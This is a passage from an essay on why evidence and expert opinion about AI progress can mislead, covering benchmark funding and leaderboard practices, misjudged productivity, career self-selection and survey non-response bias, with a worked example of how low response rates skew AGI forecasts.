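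Incentives can affect the evidence about AI as well as experts' opinions. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not learn this until OpenAI announced how well its model o3 had done. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking but released a different version. People can also misjudge AI without a commercial motive. In a METR trial, experienced open-source programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower.

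Incentives explain disagreement within a company less well. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training and the same data, working in the same organisations, often reach very different conclusions. Beliefs can also affect where people work. Hinton left Google over his fears about AI, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company that is trying to build it. A survey would then find optimistic forecasts at such companies even if salaries had influenced nobody.

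Selection also affects who answers surveys. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used polls of experts to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. According to Fisher and Severini, about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and the more recent poll had a response rate of only 31%. A low response rate can badly distort a result. Suppose 30% of researchers expect AGI by 2035, and 20% of them answer a survey while only 6% of the others do. The overall response rate is about 10%, as in Field's survey, and 59% of the replies come from people who expect AGI by 2035.

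Selection of this kind can make a group look more optimistic or more worried than it is, but it can't explain why two particular people disagree. Incentives can explain this, because they can lead someone to say what they don't believe or make one model of intelligence more comfortable to accept than another. To separate the effects of incentives from the ways beliefs influence people's careers, researchers would have to record people's forecasts before they joined or left an AI company and ask them again a few years later.
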